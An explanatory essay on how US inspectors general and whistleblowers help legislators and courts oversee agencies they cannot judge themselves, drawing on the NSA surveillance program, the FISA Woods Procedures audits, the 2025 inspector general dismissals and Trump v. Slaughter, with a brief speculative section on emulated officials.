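# Inspectors General and Whistleblower Channels as Substitutes for Overseer Expertise

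## Why overseers who lack expertise turn to insiders

An overseer is a body that has authority over an institution without doing the institution's work, such as a legislature, court or regulator. Overseers often cannot judge that work themselves because it is technical, secret or both, so they rely on insiders. The United States has written two such arrangements into law. An inspector general is an official placed by statute inside an agency to audit and investigate it, who reports to both the agency's head and Congress. A whistleblower is an insider, usually an employee, who reports suspected wrongdoing to someone who can act on it.

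A surveillance program that the National Security Agency (NSA) ran after the attacks of September 11, 2001 shows why an overseer would want an inspector general or a whistleblower channel. The agency eavesdropped without warrants on the international calls and e-mails of people inside the United States whom it suspected of ties to al-Qaeda. In July 2003 Senator Jay Rockefeller, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, heard a classified briefing on the program and wrote by hand to Vice President Dick Cheney. "As you know, I am neither a technician nor an attorney," he wrote, adding that he felt "unable to fully evaluate, much less endorse" what he had heard (CBS News, *Dems Say They Never OK'd Spy Plan*). Secrecy rules kept him from consulting his staff or a lawyer. He also told Cheney that he could not settle his doubts without "independent legal or technical expertise",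 according to an extract published by the watchdog group Media Matters (2006).

Pat Roberts, the Republican who chaired the committee, did not accept this when Rockefeller released the letter in December 2005. He told The Washington Times (2005) that the letter puzzled him and accused Rockefeller of pretending to be powerless when no senator is. In the Los Angeles Times' *Cheney Defends Domestic Spying*, he added that he had heard no objection from Rockefeller in nearly three years. Rockefeller replied that he had raised his concerns from the first day and that the White House never addressed them. Roberts was right that senators have power, since they can call hearings and withhold money. But that power is most useful to a senator who knows what to ask for, and Rockefeller could not ask anyone he trusted whether the program was lawful or whether it worked as the briefers described.

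More briefings would probably not have helped. The *Unclassified Report On The President's Surveillance Program*, which five inspectors general issued in 2009, counts about 49 briefings that NSA officials gave to members of Congress and their staff between October 2001 and January 2007, 17 of them before the press disclosed the program. Michael Hayden, who directed the NSA when the program began, told the inspectors general that nobody at the briefings ever suggested stopping it. Members' recollections, gathered by CBS News, suggest that this reflected a lack of understanding and information more than consent. Former senator Bob Graham remembered a briefing that "seemed fairly mechanical", and two Democratic leaders, Tom Daschle and Harry Reid, complained that the briefers had left out important details.

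The inspectors also found that the White House had told so few people at the Justice Department about the program that the department could not properly review its legality in the early phase. Officials there later identified what they saw as serious factual and legal flaws in the first legal analysis, and several senior officials nearly resigned over the resulting dispute in March 2004. Unlike Rockefeller, who knew about the program but could not evaluate it, most of the lawyers who could have evaluated it were not told about it. An insider is valuable to an overseer when that person both has access to a program and understands it.

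### What the overseer cannot see and what it cannot understand

The expertise gap is the difference between what people know about their own work and what their overseer can find out or understand without help. Economists study such gaps as principal-agent problems, in which one party, the agent, chooses an action that affects another, the principal. The principal sets in advance how the agent's reward will depend on what the principal can observe. *The Economics of Agency* (Arrow, 1984) distinguishes two versions of the problem.

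In the version with hidden action, the principal sees the result but not what the agent did. Luck also affects results, so a bad one does not prove that the agent was careless. In the version with hidden information, the agent has observed something that the principal has not, so the principal may watch the action and still not know whether it was the right one. Arrow's example of a physician and a patient has elements of both. The patient consults the physician because the physician knows more, and cannot check the physician's diligence for the same reason.

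A principal that lacks information is worse off for it, even when it designs the rewards well. Arrow gives the example of a monopoly utility that cannot tell which of its customers are high demanders and which are low demanders. Let V<sub>H</sub>(x) and V<sub>L</sub>(x) be what x units are worth to each kind, less the cost of producing them. Suppose the utility offers low demanders a quantity x<sub>L</sub> at a markup equal to V<sub>L</sub>(x<sub>L</sub>), which takes their whole gain. A high demander can pose as a low one, buy the same package and keep V<sub>H</sub>(x<sub>L</sub>) − V<sub>L</sub>(x<sub>L</sub>), a positive amount. The utility therefore has to leave every high demander at least that much, or they will all pose as low demanders. His example closest to government is a central planner whose factories understate what they can produce in order to get easier targets. A legislature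 that sets an agency's budget is in much the same position.

Overseers who lack expertise could in principle pay only for results, but Arrow doubted that real relationships work that way. Physicians' fees, for example, do not depend on whether the patient recovers. Contracts that covered every contingency would cost too much to write and verify, and superiors judge executives "on criteria that could not have been stated in advance". Much of the control comes from professional ethics and reputation, which people outside the profession are badly placed to enforce.

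Arrow's models assume a principal who acts optimally on whatever it observes, so they mostly leave out the difficulty of understanding what one observes. This was part of Rockefeller's trouble, since he had some of the facts in front of him and could not tell what they meant. A subpoena or a right to inspect files may be enough to uncover hidden facts, but an overseer who doesn't understand the facts already available needs someone to interpret them, and more files can make matters worse. Insiders can both reveal facts and explain them, though the overseer then has to decide whether to believe them, which also takes some understanding.

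Scholars disagree about how much control a legislature loses this way. Lupia and McCubbins (1994), in *Learning from Oversight*, describe two camps. One expects expert officials to mislead legislators systematically, so that delegating a decision amounts to giving it up. The other takes the large amount of oversight as evidence that legislators keep control. The NSA briefings are a problem for the second camp, because seventeen of them took place in secret and they left the committee's senior Democrat unable to say what he thought.

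### Patrols, alarms and the two kinds of insider

In *Congressional Oversight Overlooked*, McCubbins and Schwartz (1984) responded to the common complaint that Congress had neglected its duty because it seldom investigated agencies systematically. They distinguished police-patrol oversight, in which the legislature examines a sample of an agency's work on its own initiative to find and deter violations, from fire-alarm oversight, in which it sets up rules and procedures that let citizens and interest groups examine what agencies do and complain, and then responds to their complaints. They argued that legislators, whose attention is limited, sensibly prefer alarms. On patrol, legislators would spend most of their time on work that turns out to be in order, whereas alarms direct them to places where somebody already has a grievance.

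The fire-alarm model, in which Congress relies on affected people to complain, is incomplete as a description of Congress, since committees also do a great deal of oversight that no complaint prompted. It also has a weakness as a way to economize on expertise, because people can complain only if they know that something has happened to them. A farmer who loses a subsidy knows it, but someone whose calls the NSA recorded did not, and neither do most people whom a badly tested drug or a flawed safety calculation will harm later. Where the work is secret or very technical, there may be nobody outside the organization who can detect a problem, so overseers need insiders to report it.

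The Federalist Society's *Oversight or Abdication* counts whistleblowers among the fire alarms and asks where inspectors general belong. An inspector general is probably best classified as a patrol that Congress has stationed permanently inside the agency, with legal powers to demand records, so that legislators need not do the patrolling themselves. This classification is imperfect, because inspectors general also take complaints from employees and so respond to alarms as well.

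Inspectors and employees learn about an institution in different ways. An inspector has a duty to investigate and some protection while doing so, but is often new to the work and has to choose where to look. An employee knows the work from doing it, but nobody chose that employee as a witness. He or she may see only a small part of the institution, misunderstand it, hold a grudge, or stay silent to protect a career.

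According to the *Unclassified Report On The President's Surveillance Program*, the NSA's inspector general reviewed files on the people the agency had targeted and found no evidence of intentional misuse. This finding was useful for judging whether staff obeyed the president's authorization, but it could not settle whether the authorization was lawful. Oversight was also limited because oversight staff at the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which coordinates the US intelligence agencies, did not get timely clearance to examine the program.

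The program became public through a leak to *The New York Times* that President Bush called "a shameful act". Congress ordered a comprehensive review only afterwards, in a 2008 law (Inspectors General of the DoJ, DoD, CIA, NSA and ODNI, 2009, preface). The leak thus prompted the official review. The leaker also went to a newspaper instead of using the channels that the law provides, which suggests that at least one insider did not expect much of those channels.

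### Four links

Whichever kind of insider is involved, someone must notice that something is wrong and report it, the overseer or whoever receives the report on its behalf must understand it, and the overseer must then act. If any of these steps fails, the problem remains, and outsiders may not be able to tell which step failed, or that there was ever anything to report.

A chain like this is weaker than its parts look. Suppose, purely for illustration, that each step succeeds 80 percent of the time when the steps before it have succeeded. The chance that a given wrong ends in action is then

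0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.41.

A chain of four links, each of which most managers would call fairly reliable, fails more often than it works. Making one link perfect raises the chance that the whole chain works to only about 0.51, so a reform that deals only with retaliation probably won't solve the problem.

Extra witnesses help more, up to a point. Each insider in the example has a 0.64 chance of both noticing and reporting. With two insiders who succeed or fail independently, the chance that at least one reports is 1 − 0.36², or about 0.87, and the chance of action rises from 0.41 to about 0.56. Adding more insiders can never raise it above 0.64, because every report must still pass through the last two links, which belong to the overseer. The gain also depends on independence. If the other insiders notice and report only what the first does, the chance of action stays at 0.41 no matter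 how many there are.

### Officials who are copies

Human colleagues are never that much alike, but hypothetical officials called emulations might be. An emulation is a software model of a particular human brain, detailed enough to think and act as that person would. Copies are emulations made from the same template, which is either a scanned person or the saved state of an emulation. Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, observes that copies would start with their template's motives and loyalties. Divergence is the growth of differences between copies as their experiences differ.

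Shulman also describes how an employer could limit divergence between copies by deleting each one after a short period of work and starting a fresh one from the same saved state. He argues that a government could use this method to staff an "ideologically uniform" bureaucracy, police force and army, and could test the template exhaustively for loyalty before copying it. He suggests that such staff might enforce a liberal constitution or a treaty on dangerous weapons, but might also sustain a permanent totalitarian state.

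Nobody has emulated a human being or is close to doing so. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) defines an emulation as a model that reproduces the brain's internal causal workings, and a simulation as a model that only matches its outputs. A language model trained on someone's diary would be a simulation. If asked about a childhood memory that the diary omits, it would most likely make one up, whereas an emulation would find the memory or report that it was missing. The largest piece of human brain that anyone had mapped down to individual synapses, the junctions between nerve cells, was about one cubic millimeter, and researchers had fully checked only 104 of its roughly 16,000 identified cells.

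Work on insect brains is further along. In September 2026 the MRC Laboratory of Molecular Biology's *First complete connectome of male fly central nervous system* (2026) announced the largest wiring diagram of a whole brain so far, with 166,700 neurons, which took the equivalent of 44 years of human labor. In March, the company Eon Systems had already connected a model of a fly's brain to a simulated body. Nexithon Technologies' *The Fly in the Machine* (2026) describes the simulated fly walking and grooming, but it cannot form memories, which an official would need to be useful as a witness.

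A Stanford project that began in November 2026 aims to build a "digital twin" of the human brain. The team plans to train an AI model on about 14,000 hours of brain imaging from about 100 people, according to The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026). These scans do not resolve single neurons, so even a complete success would seem to be a simulation by the definition that Zanichelli and colleagues use.

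All claims about emulated officials are therefore theoretical. The evidence about inspectors and whistleblowers comes from ordinary people, who differ from one another in ways that no employer fully controls. How well can such people substitute for expertise the overseer lacks, and how do agencies stop them from doing so? If the officials were copies of one mind, or of a few minds chosen for loyalty, would any of them still notice a wrong and report it to an outsider?

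## How an inspector general obtains knowledge from inside an agency

In the mid-1970s congressional investigators found widespread mismanagement and weak internal audit and investigative units at the Department of Health, Education, and Welfare. Congress gave the department an inspector general in 1976, and the Inspector General Act of 1978 created 12 such posts across the government. According to *Statutory Inspectors General in the Federal Government* (2026), a guide by the nonpartisan Congressional Research Service, a Senate committee reasoned that auditors have a conflict of interest if they work for the person whose programs they audit.

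By the same guide's count, there are now 70 statutory inspectors general. The president appoints 33, with the Senate's consent, at "establishments", meaning cabinet departments and other large agencies. Another 30 work at "designated federal entities", mostly smaller bodies such as the Peace Corps and the National Science Foundation, whose heads appoint them. Separate statutes govern the remaining seven, who cover the CIA, the intelligence community as a whole and five legislative-branch bodies such as the Library of Congress. The head of the inspected body therefore appoints half of the 70, including the five in the legislative branch. Congress has also created temporary special inspectors general, such as the one for the reconstruction of Afghanistan, but none is operating now. The NSA's inspector general came under the act only in 2010 and became a presidential appointee under a 2014 law.

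Presidents must ignore party when they choose an inspector general. The U.S. Code's *Establishment and purpose of Offices of Inspector General* lists seven fields in which a candidate may have shown ability: accounting, auditing, financial analysis, law, management analysis, public administration and investigations. Most agencies do other kinds of work, so NASA's inspector general, for example, need not know any engineering. The CIA's inspector general is an exception and must have experience in foreign intelligence. Congress mostly wanted people who are good at checking other people's work, and it expected them to learn about an agency's work after they arrive.

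### Records, subpoenas and complaints

An inspector general is under the "general supervision" of the agency's head, who cannot ordinarily stop an audit, an investigation or a subpoena. Under the U.S. Code's *Title 5*, the inspector has a right to timely access to all the agency's records about its programs, can put witnesses under oath and can see the agency's head directly. The inspector can also subpoena documents and data from outsiders, such as a contractor's accounts, and federal courts enforce these subpoenas.

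A federal agency must open its records to its inspector general, who cannot subpoena them. If the agency refuses, the inspector general can report the refusal to the agency's head, who may have ordered it, and then to Congress. The right of access therefore depends on whether the agency's head or Congress is willing to enforce it.

Employees can also bring information to the inspector, usually through a hotline or web form, and the inspector must protect their identities. The inspector can start from a complaint and demand the records that would confirm or refute it, even if the employee has no right to see them.

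The next step depends on whether the problem seems to lie in a program or in a person. An audit examines a program, often across several offices, and usually ends in recommendations. An investigation examines what particular employees, contractors or grantees did, and can lead to dismissal or prosecution. An inspection looks at one facility or one aspect of a program, under less demanding rules of evidence than an audit. The Department of Veterans Affairs' inspector general used all three to examine long waits for medical care. The office audited waiting times across a regional network, inspected one medical center in Alaska, and investigated staff at a center in North Carolina after allegations that they had manipulated the figures to meet their targets. An audit that relied on the recorded waiting times would have missed any such manipulation.

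### Reporting to the agency and to Congress

The act requires each inspector general to keep both the agency's head and Congress "fully and currently informed" about serious problems and about progress in fixing them. Most of this happens through a report on the office's work, which the inspector general sends to the agency's head twice a year, by April 30 and October 31. The head has 30 days to pass it to Congress and may add comments but may not change the text. It becomes available to the public within another 60 days. The U.S. Code requires these reports to describe any retaliation against whistleblowers and any attempt by the agency to interfere with the inspector general, including long delays in handing over information. They also list recommendations that the agency has not carried out.

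An inspector general sends each recommendation to the relevant congressional committees as well as to the agency, and generally has to post it online within three days.

An inspector general can use a seven-day letter to report "particularly serious or flagrant problems." The inspector reports the problem to the agency's head immediately, and the head must send the report to Congress within seven calendar days. The head can use that time to prepare an answer and may attach comments, but may not lawfully alter or withhold the report. An inspector who is considering such a letter presumably has some leverage, since the head may prefer to fix the problem before Congress reads about it.

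This dual reporting creates a tension. An inspector general needs the agency's staff to explain their programs candidly, but they may be less candid with someone who will repeat the explanation to a hostile committee. An inspector who gets on well with them may start to see things as they do. The Senate committee that drafted the act saw the risk and judged that the advantages "far outweigh" it. That prediction is hard to check. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, once described an auditor's independence as largely "a state of mind" that a third party cannot easily assess. A legislature that relies on an inspector because it cannot judge the agency may also be unable to judge the inspector.

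Inspector general offices review one another's audits for compliance with professional standards, under procedures set by the Council of the Inspectors General on Integrity and Efficiency (CIGIE). But the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, has complained that these peer reviews check compliance with the standards but not the quality of the work.

After large frauds against pandemic relief programs, both the Biden and the second Trump administrations brought inspectors general into the design of anti-fraud measures. This makes good use of their knowledge and may save more money than catching fraud afterwards. But as the Congressional Research Service points out, they may later have to audit procedures they helped design, which is close to the conflict of interest that the 1978 act was meant to remove.

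### Where the inspector's own expertise comes from

Inspectors general hire their own staff, mainly auditors and investigators, and CIGIE runs at least three academies to train them. An office can also recruit people who used to work in the agency's programs. For more specialized knowledge, it can hire consultants by the day or pay outside bodies for studies. The most important source is probably the office's long presence in a single agency, which lets its staff learn how the programs work in a way that a congressional committee, with a whole field of government to cover, can't.

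Critics say that inspectors use this knowledge too narrowly. The Partnership for Public Service, a nonprofit that studies the federal workforce, contrasts counting the people who attend job training with finding out how many of them get and keep a job. In the critics' view, inspectors do too much of the first kind of work. Some inspectors also examine results. In 2018 the Labor Department's inspector general reported that Job Corps, a training program for young people, could not show that it had helped participants into meaningful jobs related to their training. Checks on compliance are so common because a generalist is least likely to go wrong in them. An auditor can compare what an agency did with what its rules required without knowing whether the rules are sensible.

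If that is right, an office that loses staff will lose some abilities more than others. Congress requires many reviews by law and increasingly asks for reviews of technical programs. An understaffed office has to do the required work first, so it would have less time for problems that its own staff had noticed. It would also find it harder to keep a specialist it needs only occasionally. There is some early evidence on the volume of work, though not on its quality. A July 2026 analysis by the Partnership for Public Service found that, after recent staff cuts, some offices issued dramatically fewer reports in the first half of the 2026 fiscal year compared with historical averages.

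### When an agency may refuse

Some agency heads can lawfully stop an inspector general's inquiry. Under the U.S. Code, as published on govinfo, the attorney general can bar the Justice Department's inspector general from carrying out an audit or investigation, or from seeing certain information, if the work would require access to sensitive material. This covers ongoing investigations, undercover operations, confidential sources, intelligence matters and other matters whose disclosure would seriously threaten national security. The attorney general must first decide that the ban is necessary to prevent disclosure of such material or significant harm to the national interest. The Treasury secretary has a similar power over that department's inspector general.

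These powers cover much of the work that Congress is least able to examine. The main check on them is that the attorney general must give the inspector general written reasons for using them, and the inspector general must send those reasons to the congressional committees within 30 days. Congress then at least knows that there was something to look into, which Rockefeller's colleagues who never heard of the NSA program did not know.

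Agencies have also withheld records by citing other laws. During the Obama administration, Karl Thompson, a senior lawyer in the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, wrote an opinion that allowed the department to withhold some records from its inspector general because other statutes restricted their disclosure. The Inspector General Act gave inspectors a right to "all records", so the dispute was whether "all" included records that Congress had separately made secret. The Heritage Foundation's *The Obama Administration's Defiance of Inspectors General* argued that Thompson had misread the law, and that other agencies could now use any statute with a similar secrecy clause to withhold records. An inspector who must win a legal argument before opening each file will learn little, though one can defend the opinion on the ground that Congress writes secrecy rules for good reasons and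 should say so clearly when it wants an exception.

The Inspector General Empowerment Act of 2016 gives inspectors general access to agency records regardless of any other law, unless Congress has passed a provision that expressly mentions the inspector general and limits that access, so an ordinary secrecy clause is no longer enough to block them. Most inspectors still need the attorney general's approval to see grand jury material, though the Justice Department's own inspector general does not. The attorney general has 15 days to decide, can refuse only on listed grounds such as danger to a confidential source, and must explain a refusal to Congress. The act also freed inspectors from privacy rules that had restricted them from matching one agency's computer records against another's, which is a good way to find, for example, people who claim two benefits that nobody can lawfully receive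 together.

### Seventeen errors in four applications

The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978 (FISA) allows the FBI to secretly search or eavesdrop on people in the United States if a special court finds probable cause to believe that they are agents of a foreign power. The judges know the law well, but they hear only the government's side and have to rely on it for the facts. A defendant in an ordinary criminal case may be able to challenge a wiretap afterwards, but FISA orders have generally not faced such challenges.

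Before an application reaches the court, an FBI agent describes the evidence, and supervisors and FBI lawyers approve the request. A lawyer in the Justice Department's National Security Division then drafts the application from the agent's material, the FBI's director or deputy director certifies it, and the attorney general or a designated deputy approves it. Nearly everyone involved relies on what the agent supplied. In November 2000 the court complained of errors in 75 applications, and in 2001 the FBI responded with the Woods Procedures. The agent must keep a "Woods File" with a document supporting every factual statement, and a supervisor must check the file and sign a form.

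The DOJ Office of the Inspector General's December 2019 *Review of Four FISA Applications* examined the surveillance of Carter Page, a former adviser to Donald Trump's 2016 presidential campaign, during the FBI's investigation of possible links between the campaign and Russia. In August 2016 government lawyers thought the evidence against Page was too weak for an application. The investigators tried again as soon as they received reports from Christopher Steele, a private consultant whom the FBI treated as a confidential source. The FISA court approved surveillance in October and later renewed the order three times.

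The inspector general's staff reviewed more than a million documents and interviewed over 100 people. The department and the FBI gave them broad access, although the attorney general could have stopped an investigation of this subject. Two witnesses outside the department declined to talk, and the inspector general had no power to compel them. Michael Horowitz, the inspector general at the time, later told a House subcommittee that the first application contained seven significant inaccuracies and omissions, and that by the last renewal there were 17 (Horowitz 2023, *Statement of Michael E. Horowitz*). This happened mainly because the FBI's investigators had not given the National Security Division's lawyers all the relevant information. Much of what they held back conflicted with the case for probable cause or weakened it.

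Horowitz's staff could see this because they had both the applications and the FBI's own records, while the judges had only the applications. They needed judgment to decide which omissions were significant, but they did not need to know more about espionage than the FBI or more about probable cause than the court. They avoided harder questions where they could, and did not try to establish whether Steele's reports were true, whether the investigators had chosen the best tactics, or whether senior officials would have approved the applications if they had known everything. They concluded that the FBI had sufficient grounds to open the investigation, and found no documentary or testimonial evidence that political bias had influenced that decision.

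### The audit of 29 other applications

To find out whether the Page case was unusual, the inspector general's office next examined how the FBI followed the Woods Procedures in other applications. Auditors visited eight field offices and picked 29 applications from the 3,399 that the FBI had made to watch or search Americans and other "U.S. persons" over five fiscal years. The DOJ Office of the Inspector General's *Audit of the Federal Bureau of Investigation's Execution of Its Woods Procedures* (2021) describes problems with all 29. For four applications, the FBI could not find the original Woods File. In each of the other 25, auditors found statements that the file contradicted or did not clearly support, with an average of about 20 per application and around 65 in the worst.

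The office published its preliminary findings on March 30, 2020, and four days later the court ordered the government to assess how serious the errors were. FBI lawyers rechecked all 29 applications against the bureau's wider records. The Justice Department then told the court about 209 errors, or roughly seven per application. Of these, 162 stemmed from concerns the auditors had initially raised, and the FBI found the rest in its own review. In another 209 instances, the Woods File lacked support for a statement, but the FBI later found support elsewhere. An inventory of more than 7,000 applications found at least 183 whose files were missing or incomplete.

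The department classified only four of the 209 errors as material, meaning capable of influencing the court's finding on probable cause, and said that none had undermined that finding. One application reported that the target had expressed support for an organization but omitted evidence that the remarks were meant to provoke the police. Another described support for a group when the file showed support for a cause. Not all of the errors that the department considered immaterial sound trivial. In one case, the target was returning from a country of counterintelligence concern according to the application, but the trip was on a different continent according to the file.

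The Page case may have been exceptional, since the 29 applications had four material errors and the four on Page had 17 significant ones, but the two inquiries measured different things. The auditors compared each application with its Woods File. They did not look for relevant facts that the agent had left out, which were a large part of the problem in the Page case. The National Security Division, not the auditors, decided which errors were material, and its lawyers had drafted the applications. The auditors also did not choose the 29 at random, so nobody can use them to estimate an error rate for the other 3,370.

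### Why nobody had noticed

The Woods Procedures had been in force for nearly two decades by then, and several people were supposed to be checking. The agent who assembled the file was usually the person who believed in the case, which the auditors identify as a confirmation bias risk. A file of supporting documents is also a poor way to catch omissions, since it only has to support the facts included in the application. The supervisor's review might have caught many of the plain errors, but the files generally didn't show how thorough it had been, apart from a signature on the form.

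The FBI and the National Security Division also carried out their own periodic accuracy reviews, but FBI staff told the auditors that headquarters had not used the results comprehensively to look for trends or assess the people responsible. The government therefore had evidence of errors and did little with it. The judges could not make up for this, and no opposing lawyer was present to challenge the government's claims. Even the inspector general, who had the authority to examine Woods Files, began this audit only after the Page review had shown serious problems with them.

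The FBI's director ordered more than 40 corrective actions, and the bureau later set up a group to look for patterns in its compliance reports. By April 2023 the inspector general had closed all but one of the 12 recommendations from the audit and its preliminary memorandum. The open recommendation concerned supervisors' reviews of Woods Files. Horowitz told the subcommittee that the FBI had revised its policy but still could not show that these reviews involved more than signing the form.

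## How an inspector general can be removed, starved or replaced

The attorney general can keep the Justice Department's inspector general away from certain subjects but cannot fire him. Only the president can remove a presidentially appointed inspector general, and no evidence of misconduct or poor work is needed. A president who wants less scrutiny can also leave the post empty, choose a temporary replacement, hold back the office's funding or nominate a loyal successor.

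### Dismissal and the notice rule

The Inspector General Act of 1978 required a president who dismissed an inspector general to give Congress his reasons, but did not limit what those reasons could be. When Ronald Reagan took office in January 1981, he dismissed all the inspectors general who remained from Jimmy Carter's administration, then rehired some of them after Congress complained. In 2008 Congress began requiring the reasons at least 30 days before a removal. The delay gives legislators a chance to object and the inspector time to finish work or hand it over.

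Donald Trump dismissed several inspectors general in 2020 and told Congress little more than that he had lost confidence in them. He put some of them on leave immediately, so they did no work during the 30-day notice period. In 2022, Congress began requiring the president to give a "substantive rationale, including detailed and case-specific reasons" for a dismissal, as Law&Crime's *Federal judge says it's 'obvious' Trump broke the law* recounts. The president also may not put an inspector on leave during the notice period unless he finds that the inspector's presence poses a threat, for example to evidence. He can still dismiss an inspector for any reason, as long as he gives it in writing.

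On January 24, 2025, days into his second term, Trump dismissed 17 inspectors general. According to CBS News' *Judge won't reinstate 8 government watchdogs fired by Trump*, the White House told them by e-mail that their jobs had ended immediately "due to changing priorities." Their agencies then cut off their access to devices, networks and buildings. Trump removed all but two of the cabinet agencies' inspectors general, according to AM 920 The Answer's *Federal judge refuses to reinstate eight former inspectors general fired by Trump*.

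Congress had received neither notice of the dismissals nor reasons for them. The senior Republican and the senior Democrat on the Senate Judiciary Committee wrote to Trump asking for both, and eight months later he had not answered. The White House publicly called the inspectors "rogue, partisan bureaucrats", but this was a general accusation against 17 people and included no case-specific reason for dismissing any of them.

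### Why the court did not reinstate them

Eight of the inspectors sued, including those for the Departments of Defense, State, and Veterans Affairs. On September 24, 2025, Judge Ana Reyes of the federal district court in Washington ruled that Trump had obviously broken the law, but she refused to reinstate them.

A court normally orders an official's reinstatement only if the official would otherwise suffer irreparable harm, meaning harm that money could not later make good. Reyes therefore looked at what the inspectors had lost because Trump ignored the notice rule, which was much less than they had lost by being dismissed. If he had obeyed the rule, they would have kept their jobs for another 30 days. Money can replace a month's salary, and Reyes held that being unable to perform their duties for a month was not irreparable harm either. If she reinstated them, Trump could give Congress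 notice and reasons, then lawfully dismiss them again 30 days later. She called the missing notice "a statutory violation, not a structural breach", according to Government Executive's *Fired watchdogs can’t be reinstated despite Trump’s ‘obvious’ law breaking, court decides*.

The notice rule mainly protects Congress, which did not get the warning or explanation the rule requires. Several senators filed a brief supporting the inspectors, but Congress did not sue. The inspectors had to show an injury of their own, and that injury was small because the rule could only have delayed their dismissal. Congress had other ways to respond, such as refusing to confirm successors until Trump explained himself, but the Senate soon began to confirm them.

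Reyes left open whether the notice rule was constitutional and whether the inspectors should receive back pay. She put the case on hold until the Supreme Court ruled on a related dispute, *Trump v. Slaughter*. In July 2026, after that ruling, she told both sides to prepare requests for summary judgment (a decision without a trial) and to arrange a conference for late August. The docket in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Storch v. Hegseth* showed no appeal as of July 22, 2026. If Reyes treats back pay as she treated reinstatement, the inspectors might win little more than a month's salary.

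### What *Trump v. Slaughter* decided

Congress could have given inspectors general stronger protection by allowing the president to dismiss them only for cause, such as neglect of duty. It had done this for the commissioners of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a consumer protection and antitrust agency, and the Supreme Court upheld the restriction in 1935 in *Humphrey's Executor v. United States*. Trump dismissed one of the commissioners, Rebecca Slaughter, without claiming cause, and the Supreme Court sided with him 6–3 in *Trump v. Slaughter* on June 29, 2026.

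According to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026), the majority reasoned that the Constitution gives "the executive power" to one president, so officials who use that power are using his, and he must be able to remove them at will. The majority found that the FTC uses executive power when it issues binding rules, decides cases and sues companies. It therefore held that Congress could not protect the FTC's commissioners from at-will removal, and it overruled *Humphrey's Executor*. Justice Sonia Sotomayor replied in dissent that the Constitution contains no provision on removal and that early American opinion on the subject was much more divided than the majority admitted.

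Inspectors general never had the protection that the Court struck down, so the ruling does not settle their position. Nobody in Reyes's court disputed that a president may dismiss them, but it is still unsettled whether Congress can make him wait and give reasons first. A judge could treat the notice rule as mere procedure because it only delays a dismissal, but the government's lawyers argued that even that delay is unconstitutional.

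Whether Congress can limit an inspector general's removal may depend on whether the inspector general is a principal officer, who answers only to the president, or an inferior officer, who has a superior below the president. The Court did not directly address inferior officers in *Slaughter*. In *United States v. Perkins* (1886), it had held that Congress may limit the removal of inferior officers when it lets department heads appoint them. *Inferior Officers Protections Post-Slaughter* (Baker, Bednar and Wildermuth, 2026) reports that the first judge to consider the matter after *Slaughter* ruled that *Perkins* is still good law. That case concerned the former chief financial officer of the federal disaster agency.

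Other courts are hearing similar cases. In October 2026, Judge Jesse Furman ruled for a federal prosecutor whom the Justice Department had dismissed by citing the president's constitutional powers (*Comey v. United States Department of Justice*, 2026). On December 4, *Judge allows challenge to Trump administration’s Article II firing of immigration judge* (Wagner, 2026) reported that another such lawsuit could go ahead. Baker and colleagues expect the question to reach the Supreme Court soon.

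If *Perkins* survives, it will probably be most useful to the roughly half of inspectors general whom agency heads appoint. It fits the others less well, because the president appoints them. Fernando Laguarda, a law professor, has suggested that inspectors might instead rely on *Trump v. Cook*, in which the Court upheld protections for the governors of the Federal Reserve on the same day as *Slaughter*. That argument seems unlikely to succeed, because the Court based the exception on the Federal Reserve's "distinct historical tradition", and Congress only began to create the modern inspectors general in the 1970s.

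### The case for presidential control

Eric Soskin was the Transportation Department's inspector general until Trump dismissed him along with the others, yet he took the government's side in the lawsuit. Soskin (2025) argues in *Brief of Amicus Curiae Hon. Eric J. Soskin* that inspectors general are much more than auditors, because they command armed agents who can search homes and make arrests, and can subpoena private companies without consulting a prosecutor. The health department's inspector general alone referred 2,754 matters to prosecutors in the 2024 fiscal year.

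The head of an agency cannot dismiss a presidentially appointed inspector general and ordinarily cannot stop the inspector's investigations. Soskin argues that if the president could not remove the inspector either, someone with these powers would answer to no elected official. He concludes that inspectors general are principal officers whom the president may dismiss at any time. He also thinks this rank helps them, because an inspector close in status to a cabinet secretary can say no to one. Treating inspectors as ordinary employees under the agency's head, as the eight who sued proposed to the courts, would invite the interference that the 1978 act was meant to prevent. For Soskin, the legitimate source of inspectors' independence is a custom, "founded in presidential respect rather than in law", that new presidents keep the inspectors they inherit.

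Soskin is persuasive about the power to dismiss, but his case against having to give reasons is weaker. Voters can hold a president responsible for a dismissal more easily if he has to explain it, and explaining it does not reduce his control over the office. In 1977 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel objected to any duty to give reasons, but, as Soskin acknowledges, it later suggested that such a duty would be acceptable if it set no deadline and the president could give whatever reasons he liked. The 30-day wait is harder to defend, since it keeps in office an official the president has already decided to remove. But a custom of presidential respect cannot protect inspectors from a president who does not follow it, as Soskin's own dismissal shows.

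### Empty posts and acting inspectors

Many of the posts stayed empty. *Letter in opposition to H.R. 9725* (2026), which the watchdog group Citizens for Responsibility and Ethics in Washington (CREW) and other nonprofits sent to Congress, counts 29 vacancies among 72 inspector general posts (the Congressional Research Service counts 70 posts) at the end of 2025. The total was the same in July 2026. At the end of 2025, about 21 of the 38 presidentially appointed posts (55 percent) were vacant, which leaves about eight vacancies among the other 34 (24 percent). Senate confirmation is slow under any president, but the dismissals of January 2025 probably account for much of the difference.

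When an office has no confirmed inspector general, the 2022 law puts the inspector's "first assistant" in charge unless the president picks someone else. He can choose only another inspector general or a senior employee of an inspector general's office who had worked there for more than 90 days before the vacancy, and he must give Congress detailed reasons for passing over the first assistant. This stops him from dismissing an inspector and installing a political ally the next day, as he could in his first term.

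The rule on acting inspectors has held up much better than the one on dismissals. Executive Functions' *Inspectors General in Trump 2.0*, an essay in a newsletter on presidential power, finds that Trump seems to have kept to the permitted candidates every time he chose an acting inspector. He also wrote to Congress each time, while insisting that he conceded no limit on his power to remove officials. He may have complied partly because the rule still leaves him dozens of acceptable candidates and so restricts him little. The essay concludes that most offices are therefore not run by Trump's allies, and that career officials who work quietly are better for oversight than confirmed inspectors who see their job as helping the administration.

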